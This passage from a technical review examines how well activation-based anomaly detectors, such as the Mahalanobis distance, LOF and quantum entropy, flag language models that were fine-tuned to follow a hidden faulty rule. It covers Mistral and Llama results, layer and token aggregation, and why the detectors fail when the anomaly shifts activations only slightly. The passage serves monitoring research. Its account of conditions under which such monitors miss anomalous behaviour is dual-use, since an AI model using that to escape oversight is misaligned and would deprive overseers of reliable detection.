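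If the reconstruction is right, the paper compares a Mahalanobis distance from one layer with a LOF score that combines all layers. The per-layer results for the Mahalanobis distance also differ from those in EleutherAI's report, so they probably come from a separate run. EleutherAI's comparison is fairer because it uses aggregated scores for both detectors. In that comparison, the Mahalanobis distance does slightly better than LOF on Mistral.

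### Features based on effects

EleutherAI also applied the same scores to features that measure how parts of the network affect the answer. It used attribution patching, which estimates what would happen to the output if a component's activation were replaced. The components here are attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between token positions. If a head outputs $o$ on the current input and $\bar o$ on average, the estimated effect of replacing one with the other is

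$$\Delta \approx (\bar o-o)^\top\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial o},$$

where $D$ is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" before they become probabilities. This gives one number per head, and the detector looks for unusual combinations of these numbers.

On NLI, the approach worked much better than raw activations. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.908 with these features, compared with 0.568 for activations. A version that replaced only the leading principal components of each head's output reached 0.939 with LOF and 0.960 with quantum entropy. Bob's prompts on NLI therefore cause a detectable change inside the network, although it barely shows in the distribution of residual stream activations.

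This may be because NLI sentences cover many subjects, and most of the resulting variation in activations does not affect the answer. Attribution gives little weight to such variation. Attribution also did better when the faulty rule changed the answer, scoring 0.975 on "disagree" questions and 0.916 on "agree" questions with the Mahalanobis distance.

The advantage did not extend to the other difficult datasets. On sentiment, the same Mahalanobis detector scored 0.404, which is worse than chance. The best average for attribution features with an online score was 0.852, including the squaring dataset, on which the detector did well. On the nine datasets in the table above, this average falls to 0.839, compared with 0.871 for raw activations. EleutherAI says in a summary of the project that none of its attribution methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations.

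The two kinds of feature fail on different datasets, and Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.60 between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attributions. However, simple combinations of the two did not help. Joining both sets of features into one vector gave an AUROC of 0.468 on NLI, worse than either alone, although the separate layers averaged 0.794. Averaging the two detectors' scores preserved the good result on NLI, at 0.909, but gave 0.435 on sentiment. Averaging the scores gave an overall average of 0.843, below that of the Mahalanobis distance on activations.

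Attention heads may also be the wrong components to measure. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI compared each Alice prompt with an otherwise identical Bob prompt and estimated which connections in the network were responsible for the change in behaviour. On several datasets, one of the most important connections ran between the MLPs of the last two layers (an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). Attribution features based on attention heads cannot measure that connection directly. The experiment requires known examples of the anomaly, so it is not a detector, but it identifies a specific connection that a better set of features would need to cover.

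## Choosing and combining layers and token positions

A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 activation vectors for a 100-token prompt, one for each layer and token position. A detector has to reduce these to a single score, and how it does so can matter as much as the choice of statistic.

### What different layers respond to

Before the first layer, the vector at a token position depends only on the token there. Each layer then adds information from other positions, and the last layers prepare the model's prediction. We therefore expect early layers to reflect the words of a prompt, middle layers to reflect what the model has inferred from them, and late layers to reflect the answer it is about to give.

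EleutherAI's plots of the population dataset mostly fit this picture. At layer 1, the activations form clear clusters, but they don't match the split between normal and anomalous prompts, trusted and test data, or true and false answers. They may reflect the wording, which varied between prompts. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variance clearly separates Bob's prompts from Alice's. By layer 28, the clusters are farther apart, so a detector has a larger anomaly to find. But there is also new structure that matches none of the labels, which adds unexplained variation around the anomaly.

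The useful layer also depends on the task. On the sentiment dataset, Bob's prompts were still mixed with Alice's at layer 16 and only slightly separate at layer 28.

Li and colleagues had already seen a similar dependence in 2021 with their Gaussians for the twelve-layer models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The lowest layers reacted mainly to rare words. Above them, the useful layer depended on the kind of error. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "the cats won't eating" raised the score starting at layers 3 and 4, while mismatches in meaning such as "the cats won't bake" mostly raised it only from layer 9 onward. One set of sentences with mismatched meanings was an exception and raised the score early. In BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical errors stood out.

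The best layer for telling acceptable from unacceptable sentences was 9 in BERT, 11 in RoBERTa and 6 in XLNet. Accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer of all three, probably because that layer is specialised for the word-prediction task the models were trained on. So the best layer can differ even between models of the same depth, and the last layer can be a poor choice.

### Separate layers and combined scores

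The first two columns of figures below give EleutherAI's per-layer mean and aggregated AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B. The last column gives Johnston and colleagues' layer-25 results, which appear to come from a separate run.

| Dataset | Per-layer mean | Aggregated | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.908 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.869 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
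| Modular addition | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| Population | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Hemisphere | 0.821 | 0.988 | 0.796 |
| Sentiment | 0.607 | 0.687 | 0.718 |
| NLI | 0.546 | 0.568 | 0.726 |
| SciQ | 0.477 | 0.595 | 0.384 |
| Average | 0.739 | 0.871 | 0.836 |

The aggregated AUROC is higher than the per-layer mean on every dataset, possibly because random variation partly averages out when a detector adds up scores from several layers. Suppose 32 layers each have an AUROC of 0.635, with Gaussian scores of equal spread. If the variation were independent across layers, averaging the scores would give an AUROC of about 0.97. But each layer's residual stream contains everything the earlier layers added, so the scores should be strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two layers, the combined AUROC would be only 0.68.

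Averaging out noise is therefore unlikely to explain the jump from 0.635 to 1.000 on population. More plausibly, some layers separate the two groups almost perfectly and dominate the combined score, while uninformative layers lower the per-layer mean. The isolation forest's results on this dataset also vary widely by layer, with an AUROC of 0.971 at layer 13 and a per-layer mean of 0.697.

EleutherAI's per-layer mean of 0.635 may be unrepresentative. Johnston and colleagues report 0.867 for the same detector, model and dataset, but their per-layer means on the other eight datasets are all within 0.013 of EleutherAI's. Neither source explains the difference.

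The choice between the two summaries can also change which detector looks best. On the nine datasets, the local outlier factor has a lower aggregated AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance but a slightly higher per-layer mean (0.749 against 0.739). The difference is larger for what EleutherAI calls probe-shift features. These estimate how much changes to attention heads in earlier layers would affect a probe's prediction relative to the model's own output. With these features, the Mahalanobis distance has a per-layer mean of 0.784 and an aggregated AUROC of 0.835. EleutherAI found them particularly insensitive to the choice of layer. They would be the better option for someone who had to pick one layer blindly, while raw activations would be better if all the layers could be combined.

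### The risk of relying on one layer

Layer 25 had the best average of any single layer in Johnston and colleagues' Mahalanobis results on Mistral. It detected Bob's prompts perfectly on addition, subtraction and multiplication. But its AUROC on hemisphere was 0.796, slightly below the average of 0.812 across layers in the same run, so at least one other layer did better there. Its score on SciQ was well below chance.

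Combining layers is not always safer than using a single layer. On NLI, layer 25 reaches 0.726, compared with 0.568 for EleutherAI's combined score. Johnston and colleagues report both single-layer and combined scores from one run on Llama 3.1 8B. On modular addition, layer 10 alone has an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.964 for the combined score. On squaring, layer 10 has 0.915 and the combined score has 1.000. Over ten datasets, layer 10 averages 0.769 and the combined score averages 0.741.

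That comparison favours layer 10 because the researchers chose it by its results on the test data. They computed each layer's AUROC from labels marking which test inputs were anomalous, then picked the layer with the highest average. Someone who wants to detect an unknown anomaly has no such labels. With enough labels, they could train an ordinary classifier instead.

Choosing the best of many layers also exaggerates performance. With 100 normal and 100 anomalous test inputs, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 32 independent useless detectors would reach about 0.58 on average. Correlation between layers makes the effect smaller. EleutherAI's practice of choosing one layer for all datasets, instead of one for each, also makes it smaller but still requires labels.

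A researcher can choose the layer using anomalies created for that purpose and then test it on different ones. But the choice may not transfer to another model. For the Mahalanobis distance, the best single layer was 25 on Mistral and 10 on Llama, although both models have 32 layers. The best layer also depends on the score. On Mistral, it was layer 13 for the isolation forest and layer 19 for the likelihood ratio.

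When EleutherAI looked for the best layer on Mistral, it included the score combined across layers as a candidate. The combined score had the highest average for the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and quantum entropy on raw activations. This is a reasonable argument for combining layers by default, since doing so requires no knowledge of the anomaly.

### Ways to combine layers

The simplest method is to average the scores of all layers. This works badly if the scores vary much more in one layer than in the others, because that layer then largely determines the average. The remedy is to standardise each layer first, using trusted inputs that were not part of the fit:

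$$z_\ell(x)=\frac{s_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

Here $s_\ell(x)$ is the score at layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's scores on the held-back trusted inputs. The detector can take the mean or the maximum of the standardised scores.

Suppose a detector uses three layers. On trusted inputs, the scores at each of the first two layers have mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and those at the third have mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The table shows four new inputs.

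| Input | Raw scores | Raw mean | Standardised scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous, one layer affected | 52, 80, 480 | 204 | 0.4, 6.0, −0.2 | 2.07 | 6.0 |
| Anomalous, all layers affected | 58, 58, 660 | 259 | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.6 |
| Normal | 49, 51, 600 | 233 | −0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Normal, one high score by chance | 60, 49, 490 | 200 | 2.0, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.57 | 2.0 |

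The first input is six standard deviations above normal at the second layer, but the raw mean ranks it below an ordinary input whose third score is 100 points higher than usual. The mean of the standardised scores ranks both anomalous inputs above both normal ones. The maximum makes the first anomaly stand out more, but it ranks the second below a normal input with one high score.

The choice between taking the mean of the layers' scores and taking their maximum matters more when there are more layers. Suppose an anomaly adds six standard deviations to the score of one layer out of 32, and the layers vary independently. The mean detects it with an AUROC of only about 0.77 because the other 31 layers contribute noise, while the maximum detects it almost perfectly. But the maximum of 32 standardised scores is about 2 for a typical normal input, so it easily misses an anomaly that raises every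 layer's score a little.

Mahalanobis distances are already partly standardised, because their average on the fitting data is normally the same at every layer. Their spread can still differ between layers, as can their average on new normal inputs.

Some of EleutherAI's results look like the swamping in the example. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance on attribution features computed by changing the leading components of each attention head's output. On subtraction, its AUROC was 0.991 at layer 28 and averaged 0.824 across layers, but the combined score's AUROC was only 0.505. On multiplication, the average across layers was 0.745 and the combined score's AUROC was 0.502. Uninformative layers whose scores vary widely would produce this pattern.

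When EleutherAI averaged the Mahalanobis scores from activations and from attributions, the AUROC on multiplication was 0.896, compared with 1.000 for activations alone and 0.876 for attributions alone. On subtraction and NLI, the average score's AUROC was within 0.01 of that for attributions alone. We would expect this if the attribution scores varied more and so dominated the average.

Neither EleutherAI's report nor Johnston and colleagues' paper explains how the scores were aggregated, so it is unclear whether standardising would have prevented these failures. We also can't tell from the results whether a mean or a maximum works better on quirky models.

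A detector can also join the activations of all layers into one long vector and fit a single distribution to it. This preserves relationships between layers, so the detector can flag an input whose middle-layer and late-layer activations are each normal but don't usually occur together. But joining 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions gives a vector of 131,072 dimensions, and its covariance matrix has about 8.6 billion distinct entries. The estimated matrix is only invertible if it is computed from more than 131,072 trusted examples.

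Joining layers is practical if each contributes only a few numbers, like the probe outputs in Mallen and colleagues' original detector. EleutherAI tried it with attribution features that give one number per attention head. The Mahalanobis distance on the joined features averaged 0.755 over ten datasets, compared with 0.805 when EleutherAI scored each layer separately and combined the scores. Joining was much better on hemisphere (0.850 vs. 0.666) and much worse on modular addition (0.483 vs. 0.815), so any benefit from relationships between layers was inconsistent.

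### Token positions

In most current language models, each token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last position of the prompt is the only one in the prompt that can reflect all of it. The model also predicts the first word of its answer there. The last position is therefore a natural place to look for anomalies when the prompt is a short question with a one-word answer. But in a long text, an unusual computation at an earlier position may have little effect on the activations at the last one.

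A common alternative is mean pooling, which averages the activations over all positions before fitting the Gaussian. This helps if the anomaly shifts every token in the same direction, because random variation between tokens averages out, but it dilutes an anomaly that affects only a few tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose activations vary independently, and the anomaly shifts one of them by 20 standard deviations. Averaging divides the shift by 100 and the standard deviation by 10, so the pooled activation shifts by only two standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.51. Scoring each token separately and taking the maximum would give about 0.97.

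*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which mean pooling removes the anomaly completely. Each normal sequence has one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while each anomalous sequence has one near $(-1,1)$ and one near $(1,-1)$. Both kinds of sequence average to about $(0,0)$, so no detector that uses only the average can distinguish them. The individual tokens are still easy to distinguish. The example uses a standard deviation of 0.1 around each point, so a Gaussian fitted to all normal tokens gives anomalous tokens a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 200, compared with about 2 for normal ones.

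Their remedy is to learn which tokens to emphasise. The Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared deviations along a set of directions $w_j$. For each direction, AP-OOD replaces the plain average of the token activations $z_s$ with a weighted one:

$$\bar z_j=\sum_s a_{js}z_s,\qquad a_{js}=\frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_t}} .$$

The score sums the squared differences between $w_j^\top\bar z_j$ and the same quantity computed over all trusted tokens. If $\beta=0$, every token has the same weight, and if there are also as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance with mean pooling. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to tokens that point along $w_j$. Training uses only trusted data and adjusts the directions so that trusted sequences have small deviations, with a penalty that stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

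In the two-token example, where the weights depend on distance instead of alignment, the learned direction ends up at one of the normal token locations. If that location is $(1,1)$, the weighted average in a normal sequence is close to the token there, and its dot product with the direction is about 2. In an anomalous sequence, both tokens have a dot product of about 0 with the direction.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summarisation model fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of news articles. The anomalies were texts from four other sources. AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.989 when applied to the model's representations of the input text, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance with mean pooling. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal texts, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of anomalies and the Mahalanobis distance missed 39.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the two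 sources that also contain news articles. On one of these, a set of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.975. Both methods scored 0.998 on casual dialogues, which look very different from news.

The gain was much smaller for an English-to-French translation model, where the average AUROC rose from 0.710 to 0.748 and the detector still missed 75% of anomalies at the same false alarm rate. The anomalies in these experiments are unfamiliar texts rather than unfamiliar mechanisms, so the results show that mean pooling can discard useful information, but not how often it hides an unusual way of reaching an answer.

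Taking the maximum over tokens avoids the dilution without any training. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use it to predict failures in robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Such a model receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs a short sequence of future movements. Each movement comes from one last-layer token. The detector fits a separate mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ at each token position $s$, adds a small ridge term, and reports the largest distance:

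$$\max_s\,(h_s-\mu_s)^\top(\Sigma_s+\lambda I)^{-1}(h_s-\mu_s).$$

When the maximum is used, one token with an unusual activation is enough to raise an alarm. The researchers also tried a single mean and covariance for all positions. On a task with a drawer, this worsened their measure of late and inaccurate detection from 0.19 to 0.24. They suspect that movements further in the future are harder to predict and need different features. The comparison supports separate statistics for each position, but it does not show whether taking the maximum works better than averaging.

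Separate statistics for each position suit this model because a position always has the same role. For example, the third token always controls the third movement. In ordinary text, any word can appear at position 37, so position-specific statistics make most sense for the last token or for fixed parts of a prompt template.

With this distance alone, the area under the precision-recall curve still ranged from 0.58 to 1.00 across six real-world tasks and two models. Seligmann and colleagues therefore combined the distance with a second score, which measures whether successive plans contradict each other. To evaluate the combination, they replaced each score with its rank before merging the two. Ranking puts the scores on a common scale, as standardising does for layers.

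In Li and colleagues' experiments on language, replacing the sum of the token scores with their maximum lowered accuracy on the sentence pairs from 83.0% to 77.3%. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, so most ordinary variation cancels when their sums are compared. The maximum may instead come from a rare word that both sentences share. A sum would do less well on prompts of different lengths, because every extra token adds to it. The maximum also grows with length, though more slowly. If token scores are independent and Gaussian, a normal prompt's highest score is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 100 tokens, and about 3.2 with 1,000. A threshold set on short trusted prompts would therefore flag too many long normal ones.

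## The same detectors on Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral 7B and held back Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and more capable open model of about the same size, for validation. After it stopped trying new methods, it ran the detectors on a Llama model fine-tuned in the same way as Mistral. The detectors worked about as well on arithmetic as they had on Mistral, but poorly on every other dataset.

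The table gives aggregated AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues. The first column of figures is the average across nine online detectors, three of which use attribution features instead of activations.

| Dataset | Average of nine detectors | Mahalanobis | Quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
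| Subtraction | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.890 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| NLI | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 0.528 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Hemisphere | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Population | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| SciQ | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.386 |

The detectors already had trouble with Sentiment, NLI and SciQ on Mistral. The large drops are on the two datasets about cities, where the Mahalanobis distance had scored 1.000 (population) and 0.988 (hemisphere) on Mistral. Choosing the best of many detectors can't explain drops this large, especially since the detectors EleutherAI had not picked as the best also dropped. None of the nine online detectors scored above 0.581 on population with Llama.

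On SciQ, eight of the nine detectors score below chance. If Llama's activations were the same for both groups of names, the AUROCs should be close to 0.5, so the activations probably differ. But the prompts with Bob-like names are closer to the trusted data than the normal test prompts are. SciQ's reversed labels could cause this on Llama, as they could on Mistral.

### Seven scores with the same pattern

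The detectors look moderately good in Johnston and colleagues' averages over all ten datasets, but averaging the five arithmetic datasets and the other five separately gives a different impression.

| Score on Llama | All ten | Arithmetic | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.581 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
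| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.480 |
| SAE, count of new features | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| SAE, diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| Normalising flow, prior density | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 |

The Mahalanobis distance averages 0.741 across the ten datasets, but its score on any single dataset is not close to that. Detection is near-perfect on some datasets and about chance on others, so the average would be higher if the benchmark contained more arithmetic tasks.

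The local outlier factor (LOF) scored slightly higher on average than the Mahalanobis distance only because of SciQ, where LOF's AUROC was 0.572 and the Mahalanobis distance's was 0.365. Both average 0.783 on the other nine datasets. The comparison may also be uneven. LOF's per-layer mean on Llama equals its aggregated AUROC on every dataset, which suggests that Johnston and colleagues computed it at only one layer.

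Quantum entropy has the highest average AUROC, and half of its lead over the Mahalanobis distance comes from sentiment. Its AUROC of 0.789 on sentiment is the best aggregated result of any detector on a non-arithmetic Llama dataset, though well below the 0.975 it reached on Mistral. Access to the test batch helped much less on population, where the AUROC rose only from 0.491 to 0.538.

EleutherAI applied the normalising flow and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describe activations quite differently from a Gaussian, at layers 23 and 29 of Llama. The Mahalanobis distance after the flow is within 0.03 of that on raw activations on all ten datasets. EleutherAI found this somewhat surprising because it had expected the flow to change the distribution of activations significantly.

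A possible explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance does not change under invertible linear maps. If a map replaces each activation $x$ with $Ax+b$, the trusted covariance changes from $S$ to $ASA^\top$, and the two changes cancel in the distance. The flow can be nonlinear, but if it is close to linear around the quirky prompts' activations, it would barely change the ranking of inputs.

The flow's prior density did badly even on some tasks that were easy for other scores. On addition it scored 0.489, while the Mahalanobis distance on the same transformed activations scored 0.999. The transformed activations therefore still contained the information needed for detection, but the prior density did not reflect it. EleutherAI attributes this to the shift between the base model's activations and those on the quirky prompts. The prior density still did better on other tasks, scoring 1.000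 on squaring and 0.882 on multiplication.

Its results on subtraction also varied strongly by layer. The AUROC was 0.906 at layer 23, but the mean over layers was 0.507. If that mean covers only layers 23 and 29, the AUROC at layer 29 must have been about 0.11, meaning the score there ranked nearly all the pairs in the wrong order.

### What the correlations between detectors mean

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors by plotting their AUROCs against each other, with one point for each dataset and layer. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the count of new SAE features, 0.97 with those of LOF on activations, and 0.60 with those of LOF on attributions. They conclude that most detectors that depend on activations draw the same distinctions.

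This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the correlations justify. Two detectors can have the same AUROC on a dataset but make mistakes on different inputs, and a correlation between AUROCs doesn't measure this. The datasets also fall into two clusters on Llama, with AUROCs near 1.0 for arithmetic and near 0.5 for most of the rest. Any two detectors with this pattern will have highly correlated AUROCs, even if their AUROCs are unrelated within each cluster.

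For the aggregated scores on Llama, the correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the SAE count is 0.99 over all ten datasets, but about 0.5 over the five non-arithmetic datasets. The high correlation mostly reflects the difference between arithmetic and the other datasets. Five points are too few to estimate the lower correlation reliably, and when all the AUROCs are near chance, much of their variation may be noise.

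The choice of density model had little effect on which tasks were detectable. A Gaussian, a neighbourhood method, a flow and a dictionary of sparse features all succeeded on arithmetic and failed on population, so a better description of the trusted distribution would probably not have fixed the failures.

Changing the features had more effect. Johnston and colleagues found a number of combinations of model, dataset and layer where attribution-based detectors did modestly better than chance and activation-based detectors did not. The reverse was much less common. The clearest example on Llama is sentiment, where LOF scored 0.741 on EleutherAI's probe-shift features and 0.488 on activations. But the same features scored 0.409 on sentiment with Mistral, so nobody could have predicted from the earlier experiments that they would work on Llama.

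### Whether Llama learned the faulty rules

If Llama gave the same answers for Alice-like and Bob-like names, there would be no anomaly to detect, and an AUROC of 0.5 would be the appropriate result. Both groups of researchers therefore measured quirkiness, meaning how strongly a model's answers depend on the name.

Let $L(\text{name}, \text{label})$ be the model's average loss, which is the negative log of the probability it gives to a label when the prompt contains that name. A quirky model should prefer Alice's labels on Alice's prompts and Bob's labels on Bob's prompts, so both of these differences should be positive:

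$$q_A = L(\text{Alice}, \text{Bob's label}) - L(\text{Alice}, \text{Alice's label}),$$
$$q_B = L(\text{Bob}, \text{Alice's label}) - L(\text{Bob}, \text{Bob's label}).$$

Johnston and colleagues define quirkiness as the average of $q_A$ and $q_B$, while EleutherAI uses the smaller of the two. (EleutherAI's text gives the second difference with the opposite sign, but this is presumably a slip, since it treats negative values as a failure to learn the behaviour.)

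The two definitions can give different results. Suppose that on questions where the characters' labels differ, the model gives Alice's label a probability of 0.82 on Alice's prompts and 0.55 on Bob's. Then $q_A$ is about 1.5 and $q_B$ is about $-0.2$. The model looks clearly quirky by the average, which is 0.66, but the minimum is negative because the model still slightly prefers the correct answer on Bob's prompts. So the model has not fully adopted Bob's rule, even though the name has a large effect on it.

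This resembles what EleutherAI observed on Llama. The model gave more weight to Alice's labels on Bob's prompts than to Bob's labels on Alice's prompts, and this bias towards the correct answer was stronger than in Mistral. Llama was also less confident on the non-arithmetic datasets, but it had a lower average loss than Mistral on most datasets, and Mistral was confidently wrong more often.

This may be partly because of the order in which the models learn. Johnston and colleagues often saw a model learn to answer questions correctly before it learned to answer differently for Bob. EleutherAI kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, so it doubts that longer training would have made Llama quirkier without harming it in other ways, though a different fine-tuning method might have.

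The sources do not agree on which datasets Llama failed to learn:

- In their description of the training, Johnston and colleagues list SciQ, hemisphere and authors.
- In their results, they list NLI, SciQ and hemisphere.
- EleutherAI reports a negative quirkiness coefficient on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, but it also says that Llama was "still unambiguously quirky" on the datasets where detection was hard.

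The disagreement could come partly from the definitions, as in the example above, and partly from the questions. The list in the results refers to the evaluation set, which contains only hard questions, and a model might follow Bob's rule on easy questions but not on hard ones. The authors dataset does not affect the detection results, since neither source reports any for it.

Johnston and colleagues also write that they excluded from their results any combination of model and dataset that showed no anomalous behaviour. But their averages for Llama match the figures above only if all ten datasets are included. Excluding SciQ and hemisphere would raise the average for the Mahalanobis distance from 0.741 to 0.816, and excluding NLI as well would raise it to 0.857. These higher averages would not be evidence of a better detector, since five of the seven remaining datasets would be arithmetic.

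The failures on SciQ, hemisphere and NLI therefore show little about the detectors. That leaves two non-arithmetic datasets where Llama did learn to treat the characters differently, and the Mahalanobis distance was close to chance on both.

On population, Bob says that a city is above the stated size if it is in one of the ten most populous countries. Llama learned this difference. However, like SciQ, population has reversed labels, which could make Bob's prompts look more normal. The reversal did not prevent perfect detection on Mistral, but a weaker anomaly may be easier to hide.

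Sentiment is the clearest example of a missed anomaly because it has no such extreme reversal. Johnston and colleagues report high quirkiness and poor detection on it. The network contained some evidence of the anomaly, since quantum entropy reached 0.789 and the probe-shift features reached 0.741, but the online detectors that used only activations scored between 0.432 and 0.565.

Across datasets, low quirkiness generally went with poor detection on Llama. EleutherAI found a significant correlation between quirkiness and detection performance for Llama and a weaker one for Mistral. Modular addition on Mistral had near-perfect detection despite low quirkiness, the reverse of sentiment. A large change in behaviour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high AUROC.

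### The distance between the two groups

EleutherAI found a better predictor of detection in the activations themselves. At each layer, it computed the squared distance between the average activation on Alice's test prompts and the average on Bob's, and divided it by the total variance of all test activations:

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu^{\text{Alice}}-\mu^{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{\text{Alice, Bob}})} .$$

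The trace in the denominator is the variance of both groups pooled together, summed over all coordinates. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well where this separation was below 0.01, and few performed poorly where it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

At these thresholds, the difference between the two groups' averages accounts for little of the total variance in the test activations. If the groups are equally large, its share is $S/4$, which is 0.25% at a separation of 0.01 and 2.5% at 0.1.

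We can compare this with the formula for a pure shift from the section on the Mahalanobis distance. If the activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, which has the same width in both models, a separation of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 6.4 standard deviations and an AUROC of about 0.63. The AUROC rises to 0.83 at a separation of 0.03 and to 0.999 at 0.1. This is close to the S-shaped curve that EleutherAI found. The agreement may be partly lucky, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but it suggests that much of the failure on Llama happened because the shift was too small relative to ordinary variation.

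The separation can be misleading because it ignores the direction of the shift. Suppose the average variance per direction is 1, and an anomaly moves activations by 2 units in a direction where the variance is only 0.01. The separation is about 0.001, far below the lower threshold. But the shift is 20 standard deviations in that direction, and the Mahalanobis distance would detect it with an AUROC of 0.999. EleutherAI found three exceptions where the AUROC was fairly high despite relatively low separation, at particular layers of Mistral on population, subtraction and addition. The shifts there may also be in low-variance directions.

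SciQ is the opposite kind of exception, with high separation but poor detection. Separation compares Alice's test prompts with Bob's, whereas a detector compares each set with the trusted data, so the two sets may be far apart but equally far from the trusted mean. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the extreme change in SciQ's labels may contribute to this.

A developer can't compute the separation before using a detector, because that requires the average activation on inputs already labelled as anomalous, and a developer who had those could measure the AUROC directly. If the detector then raises few alarms, there may be no anomalies, or the separation may be 0.005. The developer could plant artificial anomalies in a copy of the model and measure their separation, but the separation for real anomalies might be much smaller.

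EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The only measure it tested that needs no anomaly labels was the total variance of the output logits (the model's scores for its answers before they become probabilities). This explained 21% of the variation in separation across models and datasets. The difference between Alice's and Bob's outputs, which requires labels, explained 18%. Neither measure predicts separation nearly well enough to certify that a detector would notice an anomaly.

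The lower separation shows that the problem is in Llama's activations, which fits the finding that changing the density model made little difference. But it doesn't explain why Llama represents the two kinds of prompt so similarly when its answers differ. EleutherAI had suspected that Llama's lower confidence caused the lower separation, but found only weak correlations and says it is unclear whether the relationship would hold for other models and tasks.

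### Capability or a peculiarity of two models

Johnston and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between Llama and Mistral. Detection may generally become harder as models are trained on more text, or the gap may be specific to these two models. The first explanation would make the method less useful, because people most want to monitor the models they understand least. Johnston and colleagues note that it would also reverse an earlier finding on harmful requests, where anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

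The capability reading is plausible because a more capable model may represent more about each question, which would make the choice of rule a smaller part of its total activity. It may also retain the correct answer while following the faulty rule, as Llama seems to have done. But the experiments don't test this explanation, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The models also differ in architecture, training data and how well they learned the faulty rules.

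The evidence from other models mostly points away from a general decline, although none of it comes from a close replication:

- Mallen and colleagues saw no significant variation in AUROC across their eight base models, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. However, their detectors could use the names as a shortcut and were often near the maximum score, which would hide most differences between models.
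- Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, report a Mahalanobis AUROC on harmful content and attacks of 0.913 for Llama 3 8B, 0.892 for Ministral 8B and 0.756 for the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B.
- Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found that monitors combining a safety classifier with an outlier detector improved with model size.

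Chen and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the Mahalanobis distance generally works poorly on Llama models. But harmful requests differ from trusted ones in content, whereas Bob's prompts contain the same kinds of question as Alice's and differ in the rule the model applies. A more capable model could make unfamiliar content easier to detect and an unfamiliar rule harder to detect. Johnston and colleagues also do not have size in mind, since Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Mistral 7B.

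On present evidence, a peculiarity of this pair of models is at least as plausible as a trend. Excluding the datasets that Llama may not have learned, the main evidence for a trend is that detection fell from perfect to chance on population, with a smaller decline on sentiment. A better test would use several models from one family, trained on increasing amounts of text, and compare them only where they follow the faulty rule equally strongly. EleutherAI also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the quirky datasets as a second held-out model, but its update gives detection results only for Llama 3.1.

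The detectors would be unreliable under either reading. Even if the gap is a peculiarity, a developer with a new model cannot know in advance whether it will behave like Mistral or Llama. Johnston and colleagues, who presented the work at an ICLR 2025 workshop on trust in language models, conclude that simple anomaly detection may generally work as a weak detector. They recommend testing it on benchmarks much closer to the intended use, because the results on quirky models varied too much to carry over.

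EleutherAI called the results discouraging and concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. It attributed some, but not all, of the failures to Llama's weaker quirkiness. It gave the work lower priority but said it might return to the problem if it found a compelling and significantly new approach.

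## Backdoor triggers and adversarial images

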